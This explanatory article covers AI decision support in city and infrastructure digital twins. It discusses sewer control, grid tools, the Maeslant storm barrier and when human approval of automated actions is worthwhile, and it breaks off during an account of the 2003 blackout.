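# AI Decision Support in City and Infrastructure Digital Twins: Human Approval, Limits on Execution and Safety Assurance

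## What is an infrastructure digital twin, and where does AI enter the decision?

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a physical system and is kept up to date with measurements from it. Engineers use the model to predict or test what the system will do. Michael Grieves, who worked on manufacturing, first presented the idea in 2002, and the name came from work at NASA around 2010. Utilities and city governments have since built twins of sewers, treatment works and whole districts. Some have connected their twins to AI that forecasts, compares options or sends commands, which makes the twin part of operating decisions such as whether to switch on a pump.

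The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) says that a digital twin must mimic the structure, context and behaviour of its physical counterpart, take in data from it, predict beyond that data, and inform decisions. Information must also flow both ways between the two. The model's output can reach the physical system through an automatic command or through a person who reads a forecast and turns a valve. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Valverde-Pérez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Operational digital twins in the urban water sector*, report that some experts accept any conventional model that engineers recalibrate often, while others insist on live data. Live data is the more useful test for a system that people run hour by hour.

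That test rules out several products that vendors sell as digital twins. Many "city twins" are 3D city models. *Urban digital twins* (Dawkins and Kitchin, 2025) says that users can typically move a virtual camera around such a model, click on a building and read its attributes. The model does not compute tonight's water level. A twin also doesn't need a 3D picture, and a sewer twin may show only curves on a web page. An offline simulation may solve the same equations as a twin, but it starts from a design storm or last year's records, so it can help to size a tunnel but cannot show whether an operator should start a pump now. A dashboard has live readings but no model, so it cannot show what would happen if an operator opened a gate.

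Dawkins and Kitchin doubt that the image of a twin or mirror suits a city. Unlike a car, which leaves the production line finished, a city is open and keeps changing, and urban models deliberately leave most of it out. They prefer to treat the urban twin as what Korenhof and colleagues call a "steering representation", a picture of the system that people use to push it towards a goal. Such a picture shows the system as it is and also, implicitly, as somebody thinks it ought to be. The worry is that this implicit ideal becomes the measure of what is normal. Their remedy is largely political and includes open data and residents taking part in the steering. They also suggest that designers can confine a twin to narrow determinations and have people review them.

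Dawkins and Kitchin take from Bettencourt a serious objection to steering a whole city with a digital twin. The properties that matter most in a city emerge from countless interactions, so nobody can search the possible futures for the best one. Instead of a single twin of the whole city, they propose several, each covering one layer, with local decisions that stay within agreed thresholds. A twin of one sewer network fits that description fairly well.

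### The equipment underneath

Any such twin sits on top of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways of running OT. In open loop, fixed settings determine the output. In closed loop, the measured output feeds back and corrects the input. In manual mode, people do everything.

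A sewage pump commonly runs in closed loop, without human approval. A gauge measures the level in the wet well, the chamber from which the pump draws. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer on the site, compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and adjusts the pump's speed. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system sits above the local controllers and carries readings to the control room and commands back. *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2021), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes decision support as a layer above SCADA, where software reads the SCADA database and calculates better set points. When the control objective requires many sites to act together, a central computer typically recalculates those set points every 5 to 15 minutes.

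In this arrangement, the twin changes the setpoint at which the PLC holds the water level, rather than driving the pump directly. The PLC will hold the water at that level just as reliably if the setpoint is a bad one.

Engineers often describe the whole stack with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies in six other countries, lists typical uses of AI at each level. The table applies the levels to a sewer system.

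| Purdue level | What sits there | In a sewer system | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauges, pumps, gates | Source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Controller that starts a pump at a set level | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Alarms, set points, manual override | Early signs of equipment faults |
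| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives, operations support | The twin, its forecasts and its recommendations | Maintenance prediction, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Planning, work orders, reporting | Language models and agents, often on exported data |

A twin of a whole network belongs at level 3 by function, although its server may be in an office network or a cloud data centre. CISA puts predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. Researchers are already designing systems that do not follow this division, including one of the drainage controllers described below.

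### One decision, step by step

Gothenburg's sewer twin, as Valverde-Pérez and colleagues described it in 2021, had nearly every link of the chain. About 40% of the sewers in its catchment are combined, meaning they carry both sewage and rainwater. Heavy rain overloaded them, and they spilled about 3 billion litres of untreated wastewater a year, 2.2% of the total flow. *Implementing a digital twin for optimized real-time control* (Lumley, Jursic Wanninger and colleagues, 2024) also lists a variable climate, rapid growth and ageing infrastructure among the region's problems.

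The chain starts with sensors that measure flow and water level in the central sewers and at the treatment plant, gauges that measure rain, and status signals from the pumps, valves and gates.

The software then has to estimate the present state of the whole network, because most of it has no sensor. Before each run the Gothenburg twin uses data assimilation, which corrects the model's starting values to agree with the live readings. It also adjusts the forecast for errors that keep recurring. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized hydraulic neural operators turbocharging sewer digital twins*, give a neat version of the estimation problem. Water flowing into a manhole must also flow out of it. Their method guesses the water levels $H$ at all the manholes without sensors, computes the flow $Q$ in each connecting pipe, and changes the guesses until the imbalance

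$$r(H) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j Q_{ij}(H)\Big)^2$$

is as small as possible. Here $i$ runs over the manholes without sensors and $j$ over the pipes that meet at each one, with outflows counted as negative.

The next step is to simulate the options. Gothenburg's twin projected flows 2.5 days ahead under both the default rule, which reacts to the current water level, and a pumping schedule from an optimiser. Every hour, the optimiser recommended a new schedule that aimed to keep the inflow to the treatment plant as constant as possible over the next 12 hours without breaching allowable water levels or pump capacity. Operators saw both projections on a website separate from SCADA. They could adopt the recommended set points or first try their own plan in the simulator, and they made the final decision. The ordinary controls then carried it out, from SCADA to the local controllers to the pumps.

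The last step is to check the result against the prediction and begin again. Repeating the cycle matters because forecasts change quickly. In Gothenburg, predictions made three to six hours ahead showed a large storm on 28 June, but those made within an hour of it showed a much smaller one.

An illustrative calculation (the numbers are invented) shows what depends on each step. The volume in a storage tunnel follows

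$$V_{\text{later}} = V_{\text{now}} + (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t.$$

Suppose the tunnel can hold 50,000 m³ and the twin estimates that it holds 20,000 m³ now. Sewage arrives at 1 m³ per second and the pumps remove it at the same rate. A storm due in two hours will raise the inflow to 6 m³ per second for three hours, and the pumps can remove at most 3 m³ per second.

- If the pumps speed up only when the rain arrives, the tunnel gains (6 − 3) × 10,800 s = 32,400 m³. That would bring it to 52,400 m³, so 2,400 m³ spills.
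- If the pumps go to full speed now, they first clear (3 − 1) × 7,200 s = 14,400 m³. The tunnel enters the storm with 5,600 m³ in it and peaks at 38,000 m³, and nothing spills.

The second plan leaves 12,000 m³ to spare. Every ten minutes of delay in approval uses up 1,200 m³ of that, so an operator has 100 minutes to approve the plan. After approval, the stored volume should fall by 1,200 m³ every ten minutes. If it doesn't, either a pump has failed to start or the inflow estimate was wrong, and the operator still has time to find out which.

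### What each kind of AI contributes

Forecasting models predict the rain, inflow and demand that the rest of the chain depends on. The twin of Singapore's Changi water reclamation plant, for instance, uses data-driven predictions of inflow and projects the plant's performance up to five days ahead.

Machine learning can also replace the simulation itself. Sewer models usually solve the Saint-Venant equations, which express conservation of mass and momentum along a pipe and are slow to solve in small steps of time and distance. Lin and colleagues trained a neural network on such solutions and tested it on 485 pipes in Hong Kong's Kowloon City District. One conventional simulation took 7,721 seconds, more than two hours, which is too slow to be much use for an hourly decision. The network took 0.4 seconds. This was an idealised case in which the water level at every manhole was known, and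 inferring missing levels requires an additional search.

An optimiser searches for the best action, given a model and a stated objective. In drainage, the usual form is model predictive control, which simulates many possible sequences of actions over a short horizon, chooses the best, carries out only its first step, then repeats with fresh data. The choice of objective is a concrete example of Dawkins and Kitchin's point about norms. In Gothenburg, the optimiser's objective was a steady inflow to the treatment plant, and overflows were handled through limits on water levels. Somebody chose that objective and those limits, and an operator who approves a pumping schedule does not reconsider them.

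Reinforcement learning searches for good actions before a decision is needed. The software tries actions many thousands of times in a simulation, receives a score for each outcome, and gradually forms a policy, a rule that maps any state of the system to an action. Using the policy takes very little computing, but training it takes much more and requires plenty of good monitoring data, which most drainage systems lack.

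LLMs can use information that the other methods cannot easily read, such as the text of a weather warning or an operator's written procedures. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built from two LLM agents (language models that can call other software). One collects official rain warnings from the web. The other uses these warnings, sensor readings and written operating experience to set the pumps. In Purdue terms, information from outside the business network determines what happens at level 0. If a final check rejects the agents' action, the existing rule takes over.

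The researchers compared this controller with the existing rule, which starts each pump at a fixed water level, and with model predictive control. The test covered seven pumps and ten real rainfall events in a simulated Chinese sewer system. Relative to the rule, the agents reduced the combined volume of flooding and overflow by 69% to 91%, and predictive control reduced it by 79% to 95%. Predictive control had an unrealistic advantage because it was given perfect knowledge of the network and unlimited search, while the agents worked from 13 measuring points and the rain record. Predictive control also took more than 1,000 seconds per step but had to act every 600 seconds, so it could not have run live in that form.

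This result is promising for sewers with few sensors, but it is less clear how much the language model contributed. The agents gained mostly by pumping before the rain, and a simple rule could also start pumps when an official warning comes out. Performance also shifted when the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. Even for the steadiest of the four models, the spread was 4.8% of the average.

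### Four degrees of authority

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, a survey, arrange the field as a progression in which prediction and optimisation help people to intervene, and LLMs and agents then bring autonomous management. That is a reasonable map of the research. But the type of AI does not settle how much it may do. An LLM may only summarise alarms, while a conventional optimiser may run pumps all night with nobody watching. It is better to describe authority separately, in four degrees:

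- Informing: the software shows measurements, estimates or forecasts, and proposes nothing.
- Recommending: the software proposes a specific action, and a person who agrees with it carries it out through the ordinary controls.
- Acting after approval: the software prepares the command and sends it itself, once an authorised person has accepted it.
- Acting alone within limits: the software sends commands without asking, inside bounds that people fixed in advance.

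In 2021, Gothenburg's twin recommended actions. The Changi twin also began as an advisory tool with no direct control, and its developers expected that it could take on control as staff gained confidence. The Swedish utility VA SYD uses the same software platform as Gothenburg, but its system acts alone, with no person approving each step. According to Douglas Lumley of the Gothenburg wastewater company Gryaab, a scheduled calculation at VA SYD selects a control strategy under programmed conditions and sends the set points to SCADA and directly to the PLC.

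Software that recommends actions and software that carries them out after approval can look almost the same to an operator, because both show a proposal that somebody accepts or doesn't. The difference matters much more to the engineer, because only software that carries out actions needs to be able to write to the control system.

A digital twin can have different degrees of authority for different actions. It might adjust pump speeds on its own, for example, but only recommend opening an overflow gate. Automatic control is already routine in operational technology (OT), where a programmable logic controller (PLC) in a wet well runs a pump without waiting for an operator. AI widens the scope from controlling one pump based on one water level to controlling a whole network based on a forecast.

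### Why a mistake here differs from one in office software

In operational technology (OT), the output of the control logic is a physical event, whereas a wrong figure that an AI system puts in a spreadsheet usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. Stouffer and colleagues rank human safety as the first concern of people who run OT systems and protection of the process as the second, while an office IT department would start with the confidentiality and integrity of data.

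Infrastructure also tolerates delay less well than office systems do. In the invented tunnel above, 1,200 m³ still spills if approval of a correct recommendation comes after 110 minutes. People restart office systems when they malfunction, but Stouffer and colleagues point out that restarting may be unacceptable for equipment that controls a continuous process, and that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. This equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, so new AI tends to be added on top of old controllers.

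Unlike an edit to a document, a release of sewage into a river can't be undone. Other actions are easier to reverse. If an operator empties the tunnel early and the storm never comes, this wastes some electricity and keeps the treatment plant busy for two hours, but the operator can slow the pumps again. An accuracy score for the forecast would not show how much more harmful one mistake is than the other.

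Finally, many people and other systems depend on the same equipment. Stouffer and colleagues describe critical infrastructures as mutually dependent, so an incident in one can cause cascading failures in others. For example, a power cut during the storm would stop the pumps that the approved plan relied on.

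## What do these systems decide today, and which decisions should wait for a person?

In the traffic and power systems that operators have described in detail, AI informs staff or recommends an action, and a person carries it out. But at the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, a computer decides whether to close the barrier, and staff stand by. The arrangements differ mainly because the consequences of nobody acting in time are different.

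### Software that informs or recommends

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that staff in a grid control room may face 1,000 alarms an hour during a disturbance. aLLarMa, a tool from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), lets them ask about alarms in plain English. The software looks up the matching records and an LLM explains them. EPRI (2026) says that keeping the operational data apart from the LLM eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that such models sometimes produce. The separation should stop the model from altering the list of alarms, which appears as a table beside the explanation, but it is less clear how it would stop the model from explaining a correct list wrongly. In March 2026 aLLarMa was a free public demonstration. An update that year added "basic suggested actions", so the tool has begun to recommend actions as well as explain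 alarms.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and reviews outages for much of the western United States, uses LLM agents every day to help with those reviews. Owners of power stations and lines must submit a request before they take equipment out of service, and staff check each one because a wrong entry can cause problems in real time. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 700 new requests arrive each day and take analysts about 40 hours to review, or roughly three and a half minutes each. Each night, the agents check more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about a second each, and flag anomalies before the reviewers start work. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the tool, and does not report how many faulty requests it misses.

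Two CAISO managers, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* during the pilot that the AI's suggestions would stay advisory and that operators would make the final decision. That establishes who approves a request, but not who notices a problem. If reviewers spend most of their time on flagged requests, the software's flags in effect determine which requests get careful review, and a person can approve an unflagged request without noticing an error in it. When CAISO and OATI presented the tool at a conference in 2026, the panel answered a question about missed events partly by saying that people provide a second line of defence. People can only do that for requests they read, so reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

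Green Light, a Google project, models traffic from Google Maps driving data and recommends new timings for existing signals to traffic engineers, for instance so that neighbouring junctions turn green in sequence. In May 2025 it was live in 18 cities and covered 114 junctions in Boston, and engineers could implement a recommendation in as little as five minutes, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* also reports more than 100 retimed or coordinated junctions. Vancouver started a free pilot on 17 July 2026 that will run to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

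The evidence of benefit is limited compared with the number of cities using these systems. Google Research's *Green Light* reports a potential reduction in stops of up to 30%, which is a best case. *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, also from Google, explains that this figure is based on early comparisons of traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023. The emissions savings are estimated with a model.

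A research system called eGridGPT would have more authority. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing it for grid control rooms. Its report *eGridGPT* describes an LLM that suggests actions, a digital twin that simulates them, and a recommendation to the operator at the end. In an example from Kroposki, the operator answers yes or no to three proposals:

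- restart the communication link to substations that have stopped reporting;
- rerun a power flow calculation, which shows how heavily each line is loaded;
- redispatch generation, because the frequency of the grid is falling.

All three requests need only a yes or no, but their consequences are very different. Rerunning a calculation changes nothing outside the computer, so the software could do it without approval. Redispatching is a side-effect action, meaning that it changes something outside the calculation. It makes power stations change their output, and a mistake could make the emergency worse. An operator who has just approved two harmless proposals may not give the third much more thought.

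*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the remaining obstacles to using such tools in grid operation. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data from developers, security rules exclude cloud services, and AI has not been trained on extreme cases. The lack of training is a problem because Kroposki identifies emergencies as the time when operators most need help.

### The barrier that a computer closes

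The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and its surroundings from the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, normally sit in docks on either side of a shipping channel. To close the barrier, motors push the gates into the channel, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom. A program called BOS, short for the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides when to do this. Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, states in *Maeslant Barrier* that the barrier closes when the predicted water level exceeds 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, measured from a reference level close to mean sea level. BOS is conventional software from the 1990s, not a trained model, but it raises the same question of who should decide.

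The designers kept people out of the decision because of a reliability target. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, recounts that the barrier was to fail at most once in 1,000 closure requests, which led the contractor to choose a completely automatic procedure to avoid failures due to human error. CGI, the company that developed BOS, puts human error at one wrong decision in 1,000 and says the target allowed the barrier to be wrongly left open in only one decision in 100,000. A single error rate for all human decisions is crude, but even an operator ten times better than CGI's figure would have missed the target by a factor of ten.

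The finished barrier was much less reliable than its designers had calculated. Rijkswaterstaat had the analysis redone, and in 2003 the reviewers estimated that about one closure in ten would fail. Mooyaart gives two reasons for the difference. The designers had used one failure probability for all the software, while the reviewers estimated one for each software task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. The automated barrier therefore still depended on people, mainly those who maintained it.

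Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not achieve a failure rate of one in 1,000 and relaxed the requirement to one in 100. To meet this, the agency brought people back into the process by formalising how staff repair faulty hardware and software during a closure. It also began to plan maintenance according to risk. According to Mooyaart, its managers have had trouble meeting even the relaxed requirement.

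How much the staff contribute is hard to establish. Engineers calculate the barrier's failure probability with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which component failures can combine, and add human interventions afterwards. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, reports that the tree gives a failure probability of 0.7 without those interventions. If that figure were right, staff would have to rescue 69 of every 70 failed closures to bring the failure probability down to one in 100. The figure is probably too pessimistic, partly because, as Waasdorp points out, the software figures behind it come from an outdated method. In addition, a Dutch government review board, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023), in *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO*, traced none of about 2,100 incidents in twelve years to the software it examined, although that software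 covered only the drive of the Maeslant gates and the controls of the smaller Hartel barrier nearby. Waasdorp estimates that factors missing from the analysis, including doubts about how reliably people intervene, could raise the calculated failure probability tenfold or cut it by up to half.

The Maeslant barrier first closed automatically for a storm on 21 December 2023, 26 years after it entered service. Earlier closures were tests or involved intervention by its managers, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*. A team now watches every storm closure and can take over by hand. Rijkswaterstaat says in a contract notice, *Aankondiging van een wijziging meerjarig onderhoud van de stormvloedkeringen Maeslantkering en Hartelkering* (2023), that this team contributes substantially to meeting the legal limit on the barrier's probability of failure. When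 a control system upgrade ran late and increased that probability, the agency paid about €25,000 for two extra team members over two storm seasons.

Rijkswaterstaat chose the opposite order for the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south, where people act first. Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986) describes a team that decides on closure, with a computer that assists and checks it. If the water rises too high and the team has not acted, a separate emergency system closes the gates. Its commands bypass the central computer that carries out the team's orders. At both barriers, either the people or the machine can close the gates if the other fails.

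### When approval helps and when it does harm

An approval step is a point at which the software holds a proposed action until an authorised person accepts it. With such a step, the action happens only if the software and the person both get it right. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses a necessary closure once in 1,000 storms and that the person fails to approve one equally often. The chance that the gates stay open when they should close is then

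$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.002,$$

which is twice as high as with the software alone. If the person acts as a backup, who can close the gates when the software doesn't, both have to fail:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001.$$

The real gain would be smaller, because a bad forecast can mislead the person and the software together.

An approval step is good protection against wrong actions. If one proposal in ten is wrong and the approver catches nine out of ten of the wrong ones, only one proposal in 100 leads to a wrong action. But approval also makes it more likely that a necessary action isn't taken, so whether to require it depends on which failure is worse.

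A rough test follows from this. Approval is worth having when

$$p\,q\,A > (1-p)\,f\,B + c.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the proposal is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the approver catches a wrong proposal, and $A$ is the loss from carrying out a wrong action. $f$ is the chance that a correct action is refused or comes too late, $B$ is the loss when that happens, and $c$ is the cost of the approver's time.

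Five considerations affect these quantities. Severity and the number of people affected raise both $A$ and $B$. Reversibility lowers $A$, since a mistake that staff can undo within an hour does damage only for that hour. Uncertainty about the system's state or the forecast raises $p$. The time available affects $f$, which is close to zero when the decision can wait a week and close to one when the approver has ten seconds.

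The table applies the test with invented numbers, taking $c$ as €100.

| Decision | $p$ | $q$ | $A$ | Loss avoided by approval | $f$ | $B$ | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal retiming | 0.1 | 0.5 | €5,000 | €250 | 0.05 | €1,000 | €145 |
| Small retiming that a monitor reverses within an hour if queues grow | 0.1 | 0.5 | €500 | €25 | 0.05 | €1,000 | €145 |
| Planned grid switching order | 0.001 | 0.5 | €20 million | €10,000 | 0.05 | €10,000 | €600 |
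| Closing a flood gate in a storm | 0.1 | 0.9 | €5 million | €450,000 | 0.001 | €5 billion | €4.5 million |

The arguments for and against requiring an engineer to approve new traffic signal timings are nearly balanced. A bad plan mostly causes queues, and engineers can restore the old one. Approval is worthwhile because there is plenty of time for it and because an engineer can see things that driving data doesn't show, such as how long pedestrians wait. Once a monitor quickly undoes bad changes, though, approving each small change is no longer worth the effort. This assumes that the software cannot change any safety settings, such as the minimum pedestrian crossing time or the rule that conflicting directions never get green together.

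A grid switching order is a sequence of steps for opening and closing switches, often so that a crew can work on a line. An operator can reverse a step in seconds, but that does not help a worker who was touching the line when it went live. Planned work usually leaves hours or days for a check, so a person should approve each order even if the software is wrong only once in 1,000 orders. During a short circuit, protective relays disconnect the line in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve the action first.

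The flood gate has by far the highest stakes in the table, and it is also where requiring approval compares worst with letting the software act alone. A needless closure holds up ships, which CGI says costs millions of euros, while a missed one may flood a city. With these numbers, approval would only be worthwhile if more than half of the proposed closures were needless. It would therefore be a mistake to require approval for everything dangerous. People can usefully stand by to close the gate themselves. They can also have a veto, where the software announces a closure some hours ahead and goes through with it unless someone stops it. The gate then closes even if an operator doesn't answer the phone, though an operator could still wrongly cancel the closure.

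The case for human approval of a city's ten-year bridge repair plan is clear without a calculation. An optimiser or an LLM agent may rank the bridges, but a month's wait makes little difference over ten years, so $f$ is nearly zero and approval requires little beyond the reviewer's time. A bad plan could cause large losses that may take years to show, because a bridge wrongly ranked last keeps deteriorating while everyone follows the plan. Uncertainty also grows with each year of the plan, so it makes sense to approve the first year or two as firm and the rest as provisional, with a new decision after each round of inspections.

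The test is least reliable when $p$ is unknown. An error rate measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to a storm or a grid failure unlike any in the training data, and the approver's judgment may be no better than the software's output. In such conditions it is safer to treat $p$ as high and fall back on simpler automation or manual operation than to rely on someone's approval. The test also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, which matters for the choice of approver.

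### One action, a plan or a standing set of limits

A person can approve one action at a time or many at once. In the sewer example, an operator could approve a single action (run pump 3 at full speed now), a plan (this pumping schedule for the next 12 hours) or a standing set of limits (any pump speed, as long as the water level in the tunnel stays between two marks).

The approval workload depends on whether a person approves each setting, a schedule or a set of limits. The drainage controller that Tian and colleagues tested sets seven pumps. If it does so every ten minutes, a person would have to approve 1,008 settings a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at one minute each. An hourly schedule, as in Gothenburg, would require 24 approvals a day. A set of limits may need approval once a year.

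Approving a whole plan instead of each action reduces the number of approvals, but the approver knows less about the situation in which the software will act, because they must rely on a forecast as well as the current water level. Forecasts become outdated, as Gothenburg's did before the storm of 28 June. A plan should therefore state when its approval lapses, for instance when the expected rainfall changes by more than a quarter or the tunnel level differs from the prediction by more than half a metre (both figures are only illustrations). The software must then stop at a safe setting or hand over to the ordinary controls until somebody approves a new plan.

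Limits are even harder to approve well, because the approver has to consider every state they permit, including states that have never occurred. An engineer needs simulations and several weeks to do this, so a shift operator can't do it while responding to an alarm. Once the limits are approved, though, the software can act within them immediately. Some data centre operators already let AI run the cooling this way.

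The Maeslant barrier also runs on standing limits. BOS decides when to close the barrier, but people set the 3.0 and 2.9 metre limits beforehand, with time to debate them. In effect, people approved the closure years in advance, but conditions can change after such an approval. Mooyaart calculates that about 0.25 metres of sea level rise could make the economically best requirement for the barrier's failure probability ten times stricter. The approval needs an end date because limits that were right when people approved them can become wrong even if the software works correctly.

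### Who should approve

The approver should be someone who can judge the proposal in the time available and has the authority to refuse it. For a single action within existing procedures, that is the shift operator, who knows which pump is under repair and which crew is out on a line. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) notes that reliability coordinators in the United States have ultimate authority over the grid's reliability and stability. An AI tool in the control room should not change that. If the software supplier can change what the tool is allowed to do, the operator is responsible for the grid without having full control over it.

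An engineer who is trained to question the model and accountable for the result should approve plans and limits. Green Light already works this way, with city engineers deciding whether to adopt each signal timing. Shift operators are poorly placed to approve limits because they have no time to study rare combinations of events, but they are better placed than an engineer in an office to approve a switching step during an emergency. Some actions need approval from both. For a planned switching order, the engineer can check beforehand that the remaining lines will carry the load, and the operator can confirm at the time of switching that the grid still matches the study's assumptions.

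Other choices look technical but should not be left to engineers alone. One example is the permitted failure rate of the Maeslant barrier. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006) calculated that if the rate went from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the water level that the dikes along the channel to Rotterdam must withstand would rise by up to 20 centimetres. At one in 50, the rise would be almost 40 centimetres. Mooyaart reports that Rijkswaterstaat accepted one in 100 partly because only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike would need raising. That may well have been a sensible decision, but it moved risk and cost from the barrier to particular places behind it. Whether the people living there should accept the higher water level is a political question, and Dutch law now sets the limit at one in 100.

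The argument for involving the public directly, and not only through elected representatives, is that official assessments can leave people out. The compulsory part of Bijl's study covered the dikes but not the neighbourhoods on the water side of them, which have no dike and flood more often when the barrier fails more often. Rijkswaterstaat studied those neighbourhoods because the regional water boards and the province asked it to, and the results did not affect the formal verdict. Residents would probably have raised the matter themselves. People who live beside a retimed junction also know whether children cross there at half past eight. Dawkins and Kitchin's argument for letting residents help steer a city is strongest for objectives and limits, because setting them means deciding whose delay or flooding counts.

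The public should be consulted early, when people set the closure threshold, the permitted failure rate and the priority between shipping and protecting streets from flooding. These choices are made years before a storm, so there is time for a consultation. Operators object that their decisions cannot wait for one, and they are right about the closure itself, because BOS updates its forecast every ten minutes and a public meeting takes weeks to arrange.

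Few residents can judge whether a failure rate of one in 100 is acceptable, and most engineers would struggle too. The question becomes easier when officials explain the consequences: how much higher the water would come, in which streets, and what it would cost to prevent. Outside scrutiny can also improve the engineering. A Dutch water authority planned to strengthen the dikes behind a barrier on the Hollandsche IJssel. In 2020, the committee that reviews environmental impact assessments advised it to consider making the barrier more reliable as well. According to Mooyaart, the committee accepted in 2023 that the dike work was necessary but still wanted further study of the barrier. The committee's members were experts rather than residents, and the exchange took three years. A dike project can wait that long, and so can a ten-year bridge plan. The bridge plan spends public money in some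 neighbourhoods before others, so it should go to the city council after residents have had their say.

For traffic signals, the council could set priorities, such as the longest a pedestrian should have to wait, and leave the timings to engineers. For grid switching and flood gates, the public has to be involved before and after the event. Operators can publish what the software predicted, what it did, including any needless closures, and what the action cost. The council or parliament can then use this record when the limits come up for renewal.

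## When is a simulation good enough to act on?

A simulation is good enough to act on when its likely errors would not change the decision. A water-level forecast that is wrong by 10 cm still supports the right choice when the river is 2 metres below the top of a dike, but one that is wrong by 3 cm may not when the river is 2 cm below the top. Because nobody can certify a digital twin as accurate for every purpose, engineers have to test it for each decision it supports, and again when the physical system changes.

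### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. The equations for flow in a real sewer network have no exact solution, so the software divides each pipe into short pieces and computes an approximate answer for each. Su and colleagues note that one of the simplest ways to do this, the finite difference method, often lacks precision. Engineers can estimate the error by repeating a run with shorter pieces. Suppose, for illustration, that the peak water level in a manhole comes out at 1.32 m with 40-metre pieces, 1.35 m with 20-metre pieces and 1.3575 m with 10-metre pieces. The second change is a quarter of the first. If the changes keep shrinking at that rate, the answer will settle at

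$$1.3575 + \frac{1.3575 - 1.35}{4 - 1} = 1.36 \text{ m},$$

so the 10-metre run is off by only 2.5 mm. The level in the real manhole could still be half a metre higher, for instance because grease has narrowed the pipe downstream.

Validation means comparing the model with the real system for a stated use. *Exploring the partial use of the Mo.S.E. system as effective adaptation* (Mel, 2021) uses a model of the Venice lagoon that generally reproduces water levels to within 2 or 3 cm when it runs on measured sea levels and winds. That is good evidence that the model can show the effect of closing only one of the lagoon's three inlets, which was the paper's purpose, but weak evidence that it can predict tomorrow's tide, because tomorrow's sea level and wind are themselves forecasts. *The prediction of floods in Venice* (Umgiesser, Bajo and colleagues, 2021) gives an error of 5 cm for the city's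 operational model in normal weather and reports that the error clearly grows in storms, so people who operate a flood barrier need the figure for storms.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be. A common method is to run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions or weather and measure how much the results spread. Umgiesser and colleagues describe a test of this method on ten Venice storms, with 50 runs for each. The spread was reasonably realistic, and it was widest at the peak of the storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by wind and low pressure. It also grew steadily the further ahead the forecast went. ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, attributes the differences between successive forecasts to the instability of the weather itself and not to the numerical models in *Analisi evento 15-16 ottobre 2020*, so better software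 would not remove all of the uncertainty.

The US National Academies concluded in their 2024 study of digital twins that all this work has to be continual, because the physical system, the model, the data and the decision can each change. Some of the literature on trust hardly addresses this demanding standard. In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) reviewed earlier reviews and defined seven challenges, from cyber security and privacy to human factors, but set model accuracy aside as a technical difficulty outside their main focus. That is a fair limit for a review, but an operator who used the seven challenges as a checklist could approve a twin without anyone comparing its predictions with what happened. Their distinction between being trustworthy in general and being trustworthy for a particular task is more useful here.

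### How a twin misleads

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows what can happen when a model falls behind the system it represents. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw much of the regional grid, relied on a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole network from scattered measurements. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the program gave no usable result from 12:15 because its data showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the error and got a good result by hand at about 13:00, but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute schedule back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40. The program then failed again because its data omitted another line outage, and it returned to full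 automatic operation at 16:04, roughly two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

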